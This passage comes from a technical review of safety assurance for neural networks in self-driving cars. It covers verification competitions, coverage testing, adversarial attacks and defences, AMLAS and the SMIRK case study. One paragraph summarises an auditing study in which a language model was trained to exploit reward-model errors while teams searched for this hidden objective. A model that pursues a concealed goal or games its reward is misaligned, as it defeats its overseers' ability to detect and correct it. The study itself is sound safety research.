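The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both photograph benchmarks, removed images that a basic method could already verify, and this lowered the scores. The competition also includes VGG-16, with properties that allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 inputs. Factors other than size also make verification difficult. The researchers who proposed vision transformers as a benchmark cut them down to two or three layers to make them verifiable, and the resulting models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

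Verifiers can also produce incorrect results. Huang and colleagues cite a report of several false results from Reluplex, possibly caused by rounding errors. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. A bug in one unfinished tool accounted for 955 of these cases. α,β-CROWN had one, in a benchmark where its own team had hidden counterexamples from the usual search methods. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A clean record is still weak evidence for an assessor, because on most benchmarks the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues aim to require tools to produce a proof with each claim that a property holds.

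### Local robustness as a safety requirement

A hazard analysis of a car would never produce the requirement that a network be locally robust around 10,000 sampled photographs. One reason is that local robustness, as Huang and colleagues define it, requires only that the network give the same answer when the pixels change, even if that answer is wrong. A detector that misses a pedestrian however the pixels change therefore counts as robust. Because of this, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with proven robustness.

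Certified accuracy still depends on the sample. If all 10,000 images passed, the rule of three would put the failure rate on future images at no more than three in 10,000, with 95% confidence, provided they came from the same distribution. A camera at 30 frames a second takes 10,000 images in under six minutes. Real networks do much worse. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network trained for robustness at a distance of 2/255 classifies 84% of small photographs correctly and is provably correct within that distance on 66%. For a network of the same design trained at 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. The second network's guarantee covers a larger neighbourhood, but its low accuracy on unaltered photographs would make it a poor choice for a car.

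The neighbourhood is also a poor model of what happens on a road. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a person, but it can change many pixel values by far more than 3%. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the usual distances do not match human perception, and listed better ones as the first of their future challenges.

They had called robustness only a "low-level requirement", and it can serve as a requirement of that kind. Local robustness is direct evidence for part of Burton and colleagues' sub-claim that a network behaves uniformly across critical situations. A counterexample is also useful because it is a definite fault that developers can examine.

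Some researchers have replaced changes to pixels with more realistic ones. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a network learns to generate slanted handwritten digits, and the tools verify a digit classifier for a range of slants. Six tools solve all 72 problems. In another benchmark, one network generates a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools prove 8 of the 21 properties and refute 12. Of all the image benchmarks, this one comes closest to Burton and colleagues' template for a detector, which includes limits on position error. But the proofs cover only pictures that the first network can generate, which are at most 64 pixels wide. The moving-camera benchmark uses real geometry, but its movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

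Verification answers the objection best when a network's inputs are a few physical quantities. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of encounters without sampling. For the safety certificates, the tools must prove, for every state within stated bounds, that a controller which starts in a safe state stays in one. This is a real safety requirement, and three tools solve all 12 problems. However, the proof's value still depends on how accurate the model of the physical system is. In the quadrotor benchmark, for instance, a small network replaces the aircraft's real dynamics.

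The objection therefore remains strong for cameras, the case that mattered most to carmakers. Nobody can describe a pedestrian as ranges of pixel values the way an engineer can describe an aircraft straight ahead as ranges of five numbers. Huang and colleagues suggested deriving better specifications from the distribution of training examples and from the conventional software around the network, which might determine what the network has to get right. They expected complete verification to remain difficult, so they also called for monitors that could detect safety problems during operation.

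## Testing, adversarial attack and explanation as evidence, 2018–2020

Proofs did not scale to the networks carmakers wanted to use, which made the other techniques in the survey by Huang and colleagues important. Testing, one of these, needs less computation than verification and works on large networks. Huang and colleagues hoped it would either find faults or supply evidence for an assurance case.

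### From MC/DC to neuron coverage

The hope for testing rested on an analogy with aircraft software. DO-178C requires MC/DC at its highest level because weaker criteria can miss a fault in the way conditions combine. Take the rule "brake if the radar or the camera reports an obstacle, and the car is moving", which has the same form as an example in Huang and colleagues' survey. Four tests satisfy MC/DC:

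| Test | Radar | Camera | Moving | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Do not brake |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Do not brake |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Brake |

Tests 1 and 2 alone make every condition true once and false once, and they produce both decisions. But a program that ignored the camera would pass them. MC/DC also requires showing that the camera by itself can change the decision. Tests 3 and 4 show this, and the program that ignores the camera fails test 4.

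A neural network has no written conditions for tests to cover, so researchers measured coverage of its neurons instead. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. It is like statement coverage, but for neurons rather than lines of code. Salay and Czarnecki suggested in 2018 that carmakers could apply such criteria according to a function's ASIL, as they already do with statement coverage and MC/DC.

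Neuron coverage is easy to satisfy. In the two-input network from the verification example, the input (0.3, 1) gives a = 2.2, b = 0 and c = 0.7 in the first hidden layer. With the survey's weights, the three neurons in the next layer then receive

2a − 7b + c = 5.1,
3a + 6b − 5c = 3.1,
−a + 4b + 9c = 4.1.

All three sums are positive, so a single test activates five of the six neurons. The sixth, b, fires only if x₂ is negative, which it never is for a valid input. That test therefore reaches the highest possible coverage, so even a later test that exposes a wrong answer cannot raise it.

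Larger networks are harder to cover. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images from a standard set of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), it is 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with 0.75. A gap in coverage is also harder to interpret than an unexecuted line of code, which exposes a specific problem, because nobody knows what an inactive neuron was supposed to do.

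### Stricter criteria

Researchers soon proposed coverage criteria that a few tests could not satisfy. Ma and colleagues' DeepGauge (2018) records the range of each neuron's values on the training data and divides that range into sections. Multisection coverage requires tests that produce values in every section, and boundary coverage requires tests that produce values outside the range.

Sign-sign coverage, by Youcheng Sun and colleagues, is closer to MC/DC. For a neuron and another in the next layer, it requires two inputs between which both neurons switch on or off while every other neuron in the first one's layer keeps its on/off state. In the small network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0.5) meet this requirement for c and the middle neuron of the next layer. Between them, c switches off, and the middle neuron's input rises from −2 to 13.5, which switches it on. But a also rises from 1 to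 4.5, which the criterion allows because a was already on, and this rise alone would have switched on the middle neuron. The two tests therefore do not show that c has an effect of its own, which is what MC/DC is meant to show.

Surprise coverage compares the neuron values produced by a test with those produced by the training examples. A test is surprising if few training examples gave similar values. Testers choose an upper limit for surprise, divide the scale below it into segments, and look for tests in each, so that the test set ranges from familiar inputs to strange ones.

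Cheng and colleagues measured coverage of driving conditions as well as neurons. Their quantitative projection coverage divides the possible inputs by criteria such as weather, landscape and whether a pedestrian is partly hidden, and gives each combination a weight, which is the minimum number of examples the data must contain. This is the easiest of these measures to use in a safety case, because a gap such as "too few half-hidden pedestrians in rain" is described in terms of the ODD, so engineers know what data to collect.

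### Does coverage find faults?

Huang and colleagues doubted neuron-based criteria. An input to an ordinary program follows one path through the code, while an input to a network activates many neurons that determine the answer together. A single neuron can rarely change the outcome, so they concluded that covering neurons one by one does not test what the network does.

The early evidence for coverage had a further weakness, because researchers often generated the tests that raised coverage with adversarial attacks, which are designed to find errors. Li and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that the attacks, rather than the coverage, probably accounted for the faults found. In a preliminary exploration, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, but very few natural inputs.

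Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the connection directly. They added a term to two standard attacks that pushes the neurons in a layer towards similar activation, so that more of them pass the threshold. They then generated 2,095 test suites, with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that recognise digits or objects or steer a car. If coverage were a good objective, suites with more of it should have fooled the networks more often, looked more natural and produced a more even spread of answers. Each property had 64 results:

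| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds errors | 2 | 33 |
| Looks natural | 1 | 44 |
| Produces varied answers | 3 | 21 |

These are correlations, and the only errors counted were successful attacks. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against generating tests to maximise neuron coverage, though they did not call it useless. Yan, Tao and colleagues examined retraining in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they retrained networks on tests generated to raise coverage and found that the networks' quality did not rise accordingly.

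Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that ordinary code coverage may not predict fault detection either. This is acceptable in aviation because engineers examine the code their tests missed, but neuron coverage provides only a percentage.

Some researchers responded by changing what they measured. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) focused on the parts of a network that most affect its answers, though they too evaluated their method with adversarial examples. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommended adding measures that do not depend on the network's structure. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) released a tool with *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that reports coverage under six criteria, including the MC/DC variant, and tried it on TaxiNet, a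 network for guiding aircraft on the ground.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage, which has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' values vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that it is not a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although no test was removed. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

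Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped invent surprise coverage, a competing measure, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Studies had concentrated on adversarial examples and paid little attention to other faults, such as programming mistakes in training. Kim and colleagues recommend judging every criterion by whether it leads to tests that expose real or deliberately planted faults. They made 101 faulty versions of a network and found that the ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. Slightly altered images that had left the original network's answers unchanged exposed 46, although Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such images make a weaker test set.

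Work on coverage continues in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), which starts from the idea that more code coverage makes finding a fault more likely and looks for an equivalent measure for neurons. Nobody has yet shown an assessor how a given coverage percentage relates to failures on the road.

### Attack and defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who described these examples in 2014, found that random changes rarely produce them, so they used optimisation to find them.

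The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds them in a single step. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss. FGSM leaves the weights alone, calculates how the loss depends on each input number, and changes the input to increase it:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss and ε the size of the change. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel value moves up or down by ε.

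A calculation shows why FGSM works better than random noise. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. If ε is 8/255, FGSM moves every number in the harmful direction and shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each number moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017. Real networks are not linear, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who devised FGSM, attributed adversarial examples to how nearly linear the networks are.

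Later attacks, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), are stronger. PGD takes many small steps and moves back into the permitted neighbourhood whenever a step leaves it. Attackers do not always need access to the network, because examples made for one network often fool another. Some examples still work after being printed on paper.

Adversarial training is the best-known defence. Developers use an attack during training to find a harmful change δ for each example, and then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered example:

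minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), where no element of δ exceeds ε.

Finding the true maximum is usually too hard, so developers approximate it with PGD. The network becomes resistant to the changes that PGD finds, but a better attack may find others. Many defences had failed in this way by 2020, and Huang and colleagues described an arms race between attacks and defences.

A certified defence replaces the attack with a calculation. In one version, interval arithmetic bounds every label's score over the whole neighbourhood. If the correct label, "pedestrian", scores between 2 and 5 and "cyclist" scores between 1 and 3, the training program uses the worst case, 2 against 3, and adjusts the weights until "pedestrian" scores higher even then. Because the bounds are loose, the program may penalise errors that could never happen, which can reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

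Huang and colleagues stated that attack and defence techniques cannot certify a network directly because of their "inability to provide clear assurance evidence". An attack can prove that a fault exists but not that a network has none, because another method might still find one. Certified defence goes further and can prove local robustness, but that property has limits as a safety requirement.

### Safety hazards and security threats

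The importance of an adversarial example to an assessor depends partly on who or what could produce it. Safety engineers deal mainly with events that nobody intends, such as rain, dirt on a lens or a worn sign. These events have frequencies, so an assessment under ISO 26262 can include how often a driving situation arises. Security engineers deal with an opponent who looks for the worst input and can keep trying. The car industry has a separate standard for cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434.

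A pixel pattern that random noise would almost never produce may add little to the risk of accidents, but its rarity does not protect against an attacker who can calculate it. The rule of three also fails against an attacker, who does not draw inputs from the distribution that the tests came from.

The two concerns overlap, since an attacker who alters a road sign can create a hazard. Attack methods can also reveal faults that can occur without an attacker. In an example that Huang and colleagues reproduce, rotating an image by at most 30 degrees and shifting it by at most three pixels makes a network label a car as a dog. A badly mounted camera could also tilt an image. Kim and colleagues warn, however, that testing only with adversarial examples misses ordinary and borderline cases, which are at least as important for the network's normal function.

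### Explanations of single answers

A local attribution method scores each part of an input by its contribution to one answer. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the answer would change if a pixel changed slightly.

Gradients can miss the obvious cause. Suppose that an alarm score rises with the strength of a radar echo, from 0 for no echo to 1 at strength 1, and stays at 1 for stronger echoes. At strength 2, a slight change in the echo makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the echo gets no credit for the alarm. Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

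IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the score. The contributions of the inputs always add up to f(x) − f(x′), but they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets a contribution of zero, even one on a black tyre that helped the network recognise a car.

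Other methods vary the input. LIME fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the network's behaviour around one input. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features.

A heat map can look convincing even if it doesn't reflect what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested for this by replacing trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checking whether the maps changed as they should. It also tested networks trained on randomly assigned labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, passed the checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, failed because their maps still outlined the object after the weights had become random. An investigator who saw such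 an outline around a pedestrian could wrongly conclude that the network had recognised the pedestrian.

### Accident investigation and hidden goals

An accident investigator needs to explain a particular event. In the Tempe crash, the most useful evidence was the record of what the sensors detected, how the software classified it and when each command followed. A heat map might have helped show why the software misclassified the woman as a vehicle, but it would not have shown the one-second delay before braking. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks in its guidance for data recording to support accident investigations, as well as explanations for developers, auditors and pilots. If nobody can fully understand a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

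Alignment researchers look inside a model for the goal behind its answers so that they can predict its future behaviour. TCAV, an early method covered in Huang and colleagues' survey, is a step towards this. It finds a direction in a layer's neuron values that represents a human concept, such as stripes, and measures how often moving in that direction raises the score for a label such as "zebra". However, the user has to supply the concept, so TCAV cannot test for a goal the user has not thought of.

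Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could find such a goal. They trained a language model to exploit the errors of the reward model that scores answers during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it. One of their tools was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks neuron values down into many separate features without a list of concepts prepared in advance. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. The researchers could judge whether each team had succeeded because they had planted the objective themselves, but nobody would have a known answer to check against if a model had acquired a goal unnoticed in training.

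## Assurance across the machine learning lifecycle, 2019–2021

Tests, attacks and explanations examine a network after training, but some faults arise earlier, such as when developers collect too few pictures of pedestrians in rain. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) therefore surveyed the evidence that developers can gather at every step from data collection to maintenance. Ashmore came from the British government's defence laboratory and the other two from the University of York. A York group that included Calinescu and Paterson built on the survey in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which set out how to construct a safety case for a learned component.

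Ashmore and colleagues divide the lifecycle into four stages. For each stage, they list desiderata, the properties its product should have before anyone relies on it in a safety argument. They then match existing methods to these properties and name 35 open challenges.

| Stage | Desiderata | Open challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Relevant (fits the intended use); complete (covers the conditions of use); balanced (no class or feature is too rare); accurate (measurements and labels are correct) | 11 |
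| Model learning | Performant (scores well on suitable measures); robust (copes with inputs that differ from the training data); reusable (can serve in other systems); interpretable (people can analyse its output) | 10 |
| Model verification | Comprehensive (covers all requirements and operating conditions); contextually relevant (relates to real conditions of use); comprehensible (its users understand it) | 8 |
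| Model deployment | Fit for purpose (performs in the system as it did in verification); tolerated (the system copes with wrong outputs); adaptable (developers can update it safely) | 6 |

A data set can be balanced but incomplete. It might contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but if every dog is on grass and every cat is indoors, a network can learn to tell them apart by the background instead of the animal.

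### Complete data

Ashmore and colleagues distinguish four sets of inputs to judge completeness. The input domain is everything the model can accept. For greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has about 158,000 digits, and nearly all of them are noise. The operational domain is the much smaller set of inputs expected in use, including images taken with a fly on the camera lens. The failure domain contains inputs that arise when another part of the system breaks, such as images taken through a cracked lens. The adversarial domain contains inputs an attacker might supply.

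Developers can search the input domain for large regions without any examples, so that the system can detect when an input falls inside one. For the failure domain, they can use the system's design to list the faults that would affect the model's input, then simulate the results. The operational domain is harder because nobody has a full description of it. Developers usually divide it into conditions. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a system must recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. This gives 16,856 combinations, and a check might show that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. But the grid includes only conditions that someone thought to list, and Ashmore and colleagues call measuring completeness in the operational domain an open challenge.

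### Suitable measures of performance

A model is performant if it does well on measures that matter for its use. Accuracy alone can be misleading. If 100 of 10,000 test images contain a pedestrian, a detector that never reports one is 99% accurate. A confusion matrix is more informative because it counts, for each true class, how often the model predicted each class. Developers can also plot the share of pedestrians found against the share of false alarms as they vary the model's threshold, and weight the two kinds of error by how serious each is.

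Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts eye patients by urgency. It classified 13 urgent cases as routine, while one specialist in the comparison did so 20 times. This comparison is useful to a hospital, but someone still has to decide how much worse it is to send an urgent patient home than a semi-urgent one. Ashmore and colleagues find that researchers too often report simple scores without explaining their relevance. Choosing measures that represent the context of use is another open challenge.

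### Verification in context

Verification is contextually relevant if its results apply to conditions the system will meet. For a car, robustness to weather is more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. The tool DeepTest adds artificial fog or lens distortion to road images and checks whether a driving network still gives the same answer. This is metamorphic testing, which relies on a known relation between the answers for the original and altered images, so nobody has to label the altered image. DeepRoad does much the same with images from a generative network.

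Both tools are specific to driving, and Ashmore and colleagues found no general framework for other uses. They also list mapping requirements to a model's features as an unsolved problem. This problem affects formal verification most. Hawkins and colleagues remark that a proof covering pixel changes below 0.06 gives little information about robustness in rain.

### Tolerating wrong outputs

Ashmore and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a learned model to be as reliable as conventional components, so the rest of the system must detect and replace wrong outputs. A monitor can compare each output with a range of reasonable values and, if necessary, switch to conventional software, a fixed safe value or the last good output. But a monitor that is too strict removes the benefit of using a learned model, and nobody knows in general how strict it should be.

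A system can also take a vote among the outputs of several models. But models trained on the same data may well share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did, and how independent the models can be is one of the open challenges.

Developers can therefore learn from the survey which methods support which property, but rarely how much is enough, as Ashmore and colleagues admit for test coverage. How much is enough for the whole system depends on its hazards, and the survey takes the requirements derived from those hazards as given.

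### From hazard to safety case

AMLAS adds two stages before data management to derive those requirements. Engineers first use the hazard analysis of the whole system to decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet, allowing for other safeguards such as a second sensor or a human who can intervene. They then translate these into requirements they can measure on the model. Mohseni and colleagues describe the two stages as the link between a system's hazards and the requirements on one of its components.

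The guidance illustrates the translation with pedestrian detection at crossings, which Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch had studied in 2020 with several of the York researchers. The requirement for the car as a whole is that the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away. The model draws boxes on an image, so one requirement for the model is that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The model must also detect people with an accuracy of at least 93%, and must do so whatever their pose. Requirements under AMLAS must always cover both performance and robustness. Citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying on a single measure is likely to produce systems that meet the acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways.

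Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a template of claims that developers complete with their own evidence. The top claim, that the component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment, rests on one claim about development and one about deployment. The development claim holds if the requirements on the model are a valid translation of the safety requirements and the model satisfies them. Each requirement on the model has its own claim, supported by tests, formal verification or both. Arguments about the data and the training process give the assessor reasons to trust the result. For deployment, developers need integration tests and must show that the system can detect the model's anticipated errors in operation and respond safely.

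AMLAS also requires three separate data sets. Developers train the model on the first and test it on the second. The third, the verification data, comes from a team that looks for realistic ways to make the model fail. That team does not show the developers its examples, because they might otherwise train the model to avoid those failures without fixing the weakness that caused them.

The guidance assumes that the safety requirements of the whole system are correct, including the targets for acceptable risk. It is written mainly for supervised learning that ends before the product enters service. Hawkins and colleagues thought that the guidance, in particular its advice on safety requirements and data, might also help with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

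### SMIRK, a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a Swedish team (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a complete system that anyone can inspect. SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. It includes a safety cage, the approach favoured in the 2018 survey that Markus Borg led.

When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the safety cage checks whether the image resembles the training data. A second network compresses the image and reconstructs it, and a large difference between the two versions suggests an unfamiliar input. A few rules also check for physical impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes if the combined confidence is high enough.

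Borg and colleagues kept the ODD as small as they could: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. Even so, their safety case consists of 34 documents, data sets and other items. It deals with two hazards:

| | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
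| Rating | Very severe, but the driver can still brake | Severe, and the driver has no chance to counteract it |
| Performance requirement | The network misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | It makes at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres |
| Robustness requirement | It finds upright pedestrians of any pose, size and appearance | The component rejects false detections that do not resemble the training data |
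| Data requirement | All types of pedestrian in the ODD, at distances from 10 to 100 metres | Other objects that may appear in the ODD |
| Simulated data | 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures | 100 scenarios with five geometric shapes |
| System tests | 25 scenarios, and the same 25 with small random changes | 13 scenarios, and the same 13 with small random changes |

A matrix links the requirements on the network to the requirements on the data. It restores some of the traceability that engineers lose inside a network, because an assessor can see which examples are meant to train the network in which behaviour.

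The numbers have a weaker basis. One further requirement is 93% accuracy within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues took this figure from the example in AMLAS and then checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but they did not calculate it from a tolerable number of injuries. Another requirement is that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the network must miss the pedestrian in no more than one image. If misses in successive images were independent, a network that missed 7% of pedestrians would break this rule in about 4% of sequences, four times the permitted share. Real misses are more likely to cluster, because successive images show the same person in nearly the same pose.

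The developers used 27,843 validation images to choose the confidence threshold above which the network reports a pedestrian. With a threshold of 0.448, the network met the limit on false detections. Engineers from another company then tested the network on three figures that were new to it: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Borg and colleagues claim that their evidence is sufficient for the learned component.

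Several doubts remain, some of which they raise themselves. The network's score does not match the hazard, because a detection counts as false if its box overlaps too little with the correct one, even when the box contains a pedestrian and the car should brake. The 25 pedestrian scenarios for the system tests cover every pair of conditions but only 1% of the 2,430 combinations. Even if all 50 runs succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, and that bound would hold only if the scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, which they are not.

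The safety cage's results for close-up images were so unreliable that the team switched off its check for unfamiliar images for objects nearer than 10 metres. Beyond that distance, an object that the cage has rejected once stays rejected. A single mistake by the cage, which is meant to prevent ghost braking, can therefore stop SMIRK from braking for a real pedestrian.

The largest doubt about SMIRK concerns its simulator, and Borg and colleagues conclude that synthetic data particularly limit the validity of the negative examples. Five plain shapes represent everything that a camera might mistake for a person. The range of human figures is also limited, and doesn't include someone pushing a bicycle, as the woman killed in Tempe was. SMIRK shows that a team other than the inventors of AMLAS can apply the method from hazard analysis to testing, but Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should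 ever use the system in a real vehicle.

### A probability of failure

An assessor could accept every item in the SMIRK case and still not know how likely the car is to hit someone. For instance, the limit on false detections applies to single images. To calculate a rate of ghost braking from it, engineers would also need to know how often the radar reports a harmless object and how many consecutive false detections trigger the brakes. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot measure a model's risk directly and have to use measures such as accuracy instead. These measures treat all errors alike, although misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

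Ashmore and colleagues point out that engineers know much less about the typical mistakes in machine learning than about those in conventional software. A list of satisfied desiderata is therefore weaker evidence than the equivalent documentation for conventional software.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to get from lifecycle evidence to a number. Their measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which IEC 61508 uses for systems that act only when called upon, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. For a network that classifies images,

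pfd = Σ O(x) · e(x),

where O(x) is the probability that input x occurs in operation, and e(x) is 1 if the network is wrong about x and 0 if it is right. The probabilities O(x) together form the operational profile. Suppose that a network is wrong about 1% of images by day and 10% at night. If a tenth of its inputs come at night, the pfd is 1.9%. If half do, it is 5.5%, although the network is the same.

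Zhao and colleagues use the lifecycle evidence to form an initial belief about the probability of failure on demand (pfd), then update that belief with operating experience. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible value of the pfd, which adds assumptions nobody can justify. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the pfd is below some bound. It then uses the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement.

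A simple case illustrates the method. An assessor has confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε, and the system needs a pfd of at most p, which is larger than ε. In the least favourable case, the pfd is exactly ε if the assessor is right. If the assessor is wrong, it is only just above p, where failures are rare enough to escape notice for longest. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the system meets its target is

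θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If p is one in 10,000 and ε is one in 100,000, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 demands without a failure. The rule of three would require 30,000 for a 95% bound, though confidence has a somewhat different meaning there. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the Bayesian calculation needs about 32,700 demands and no longer has an advantage. If the lifecycle evidence supports only the target itself, so that ε equals p, no amount of failure-free operation raises the assessor's confidence.

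The result therefore depends heavily on θ, but Zhao and colleagues offer only what they call an initial idea of how to obtain it. They divide a network's error into three parts. The first is unavoidable because the right answer is itself uncertain, as when two people label the same image differently. The second arises if the chosen type of network cannot represent the best solution, and the third if training fails to find the best network of that type. Good work at each stage should reduce the second and third parts towards zero. This gives assessors a reason to value the desiderata, but no rule for converting complete data or a robustness proof into a value of θ such as 90%. Butler and Finelli's problem also remains. For a target of one failure in a billion demands, with ε again ten times lower and θ at 90%, the assessor would need some 830 million demands without a failure.

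The calculation also assumes that the network does not change, that failures on different demands are independent, and that someone recognises every failure. Zhao and colleagues believe that dependence between successive demands matters little when failures are rare, but they call for further study. If each camera image counts as a demand, 8,300 demands amount to less than 14 minutes of video for SMIRK, which processes ten images a second, and may show only a few people. It would be more sensible to count each encounter with a pedestrian as a demand, but 8,300 encounters would take far longer to collect. Work on measuring reliability continued in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) and *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023).

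Finally, the operational profile has to stay constant, which Zhao and colleagues call a major challenge for every argument from operating experience. This requirement conflicts with their own advice to put systems with too little evidence into service under restrictions and relax these as confidence grows. A car whose record comes from dry roads in daylight meets different inputs when it is first allowed to drive at night. Zhao and colleagues point to newer statistical methods for such changes, which they expect to be able to add to their own.

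## Sorting safety methods by type of model error, 2019–2022

A self-driving car trained only on daytime driving will probably make more mistakes at night. Developers can reduce those mistakes through better training or add a monitor that catches some of them on the road. Sina Mohseni, who worked at Texas A&M University and the chip maker NVIDIA, surveyed both approaches with colleagues, first for cars and then for machine learning in general.

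In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) identified five areas where learned models fall short of the car industry's standards: specification, transparency, verification, performance and monitoring. They sorted the available methods by Varshney's strategies. Because they considered inherently safe design a distant prospect, they concentrated on safety margins, through training that makes a model more robust, and on safe fail, through monitors. They treated adversarial attacks as a security issue.

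Mohseni and colleagues reviewed about 300 papers for their 2021 taxonomy, which also covers adversarial attacks. It sorts safety methods into three strategies: inherently safe design, better performance and robustness, and run-time error detection. It defines the errors these strategies are meant to prevent or catch.

### Three types of error

The generalisation error is the true error that developers estimate with a test set. For a model h, it is the probability that the answer h(x) differs from the right answer y on a new case from D, the distribution that supplied the training examples:

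R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Wrong labels, rare classes or a network with too little capacity can all raise it.

Distributional error is the increase in the error rate when the distribution in operation, p_T(x, y), differs from the one in training, p_S(x, y). If a detector errs on 1% of images like those it learned from and on 4% of images taken at night, its distributional error at night is three percentage points. Mohseni and colleagues describe three common causes:

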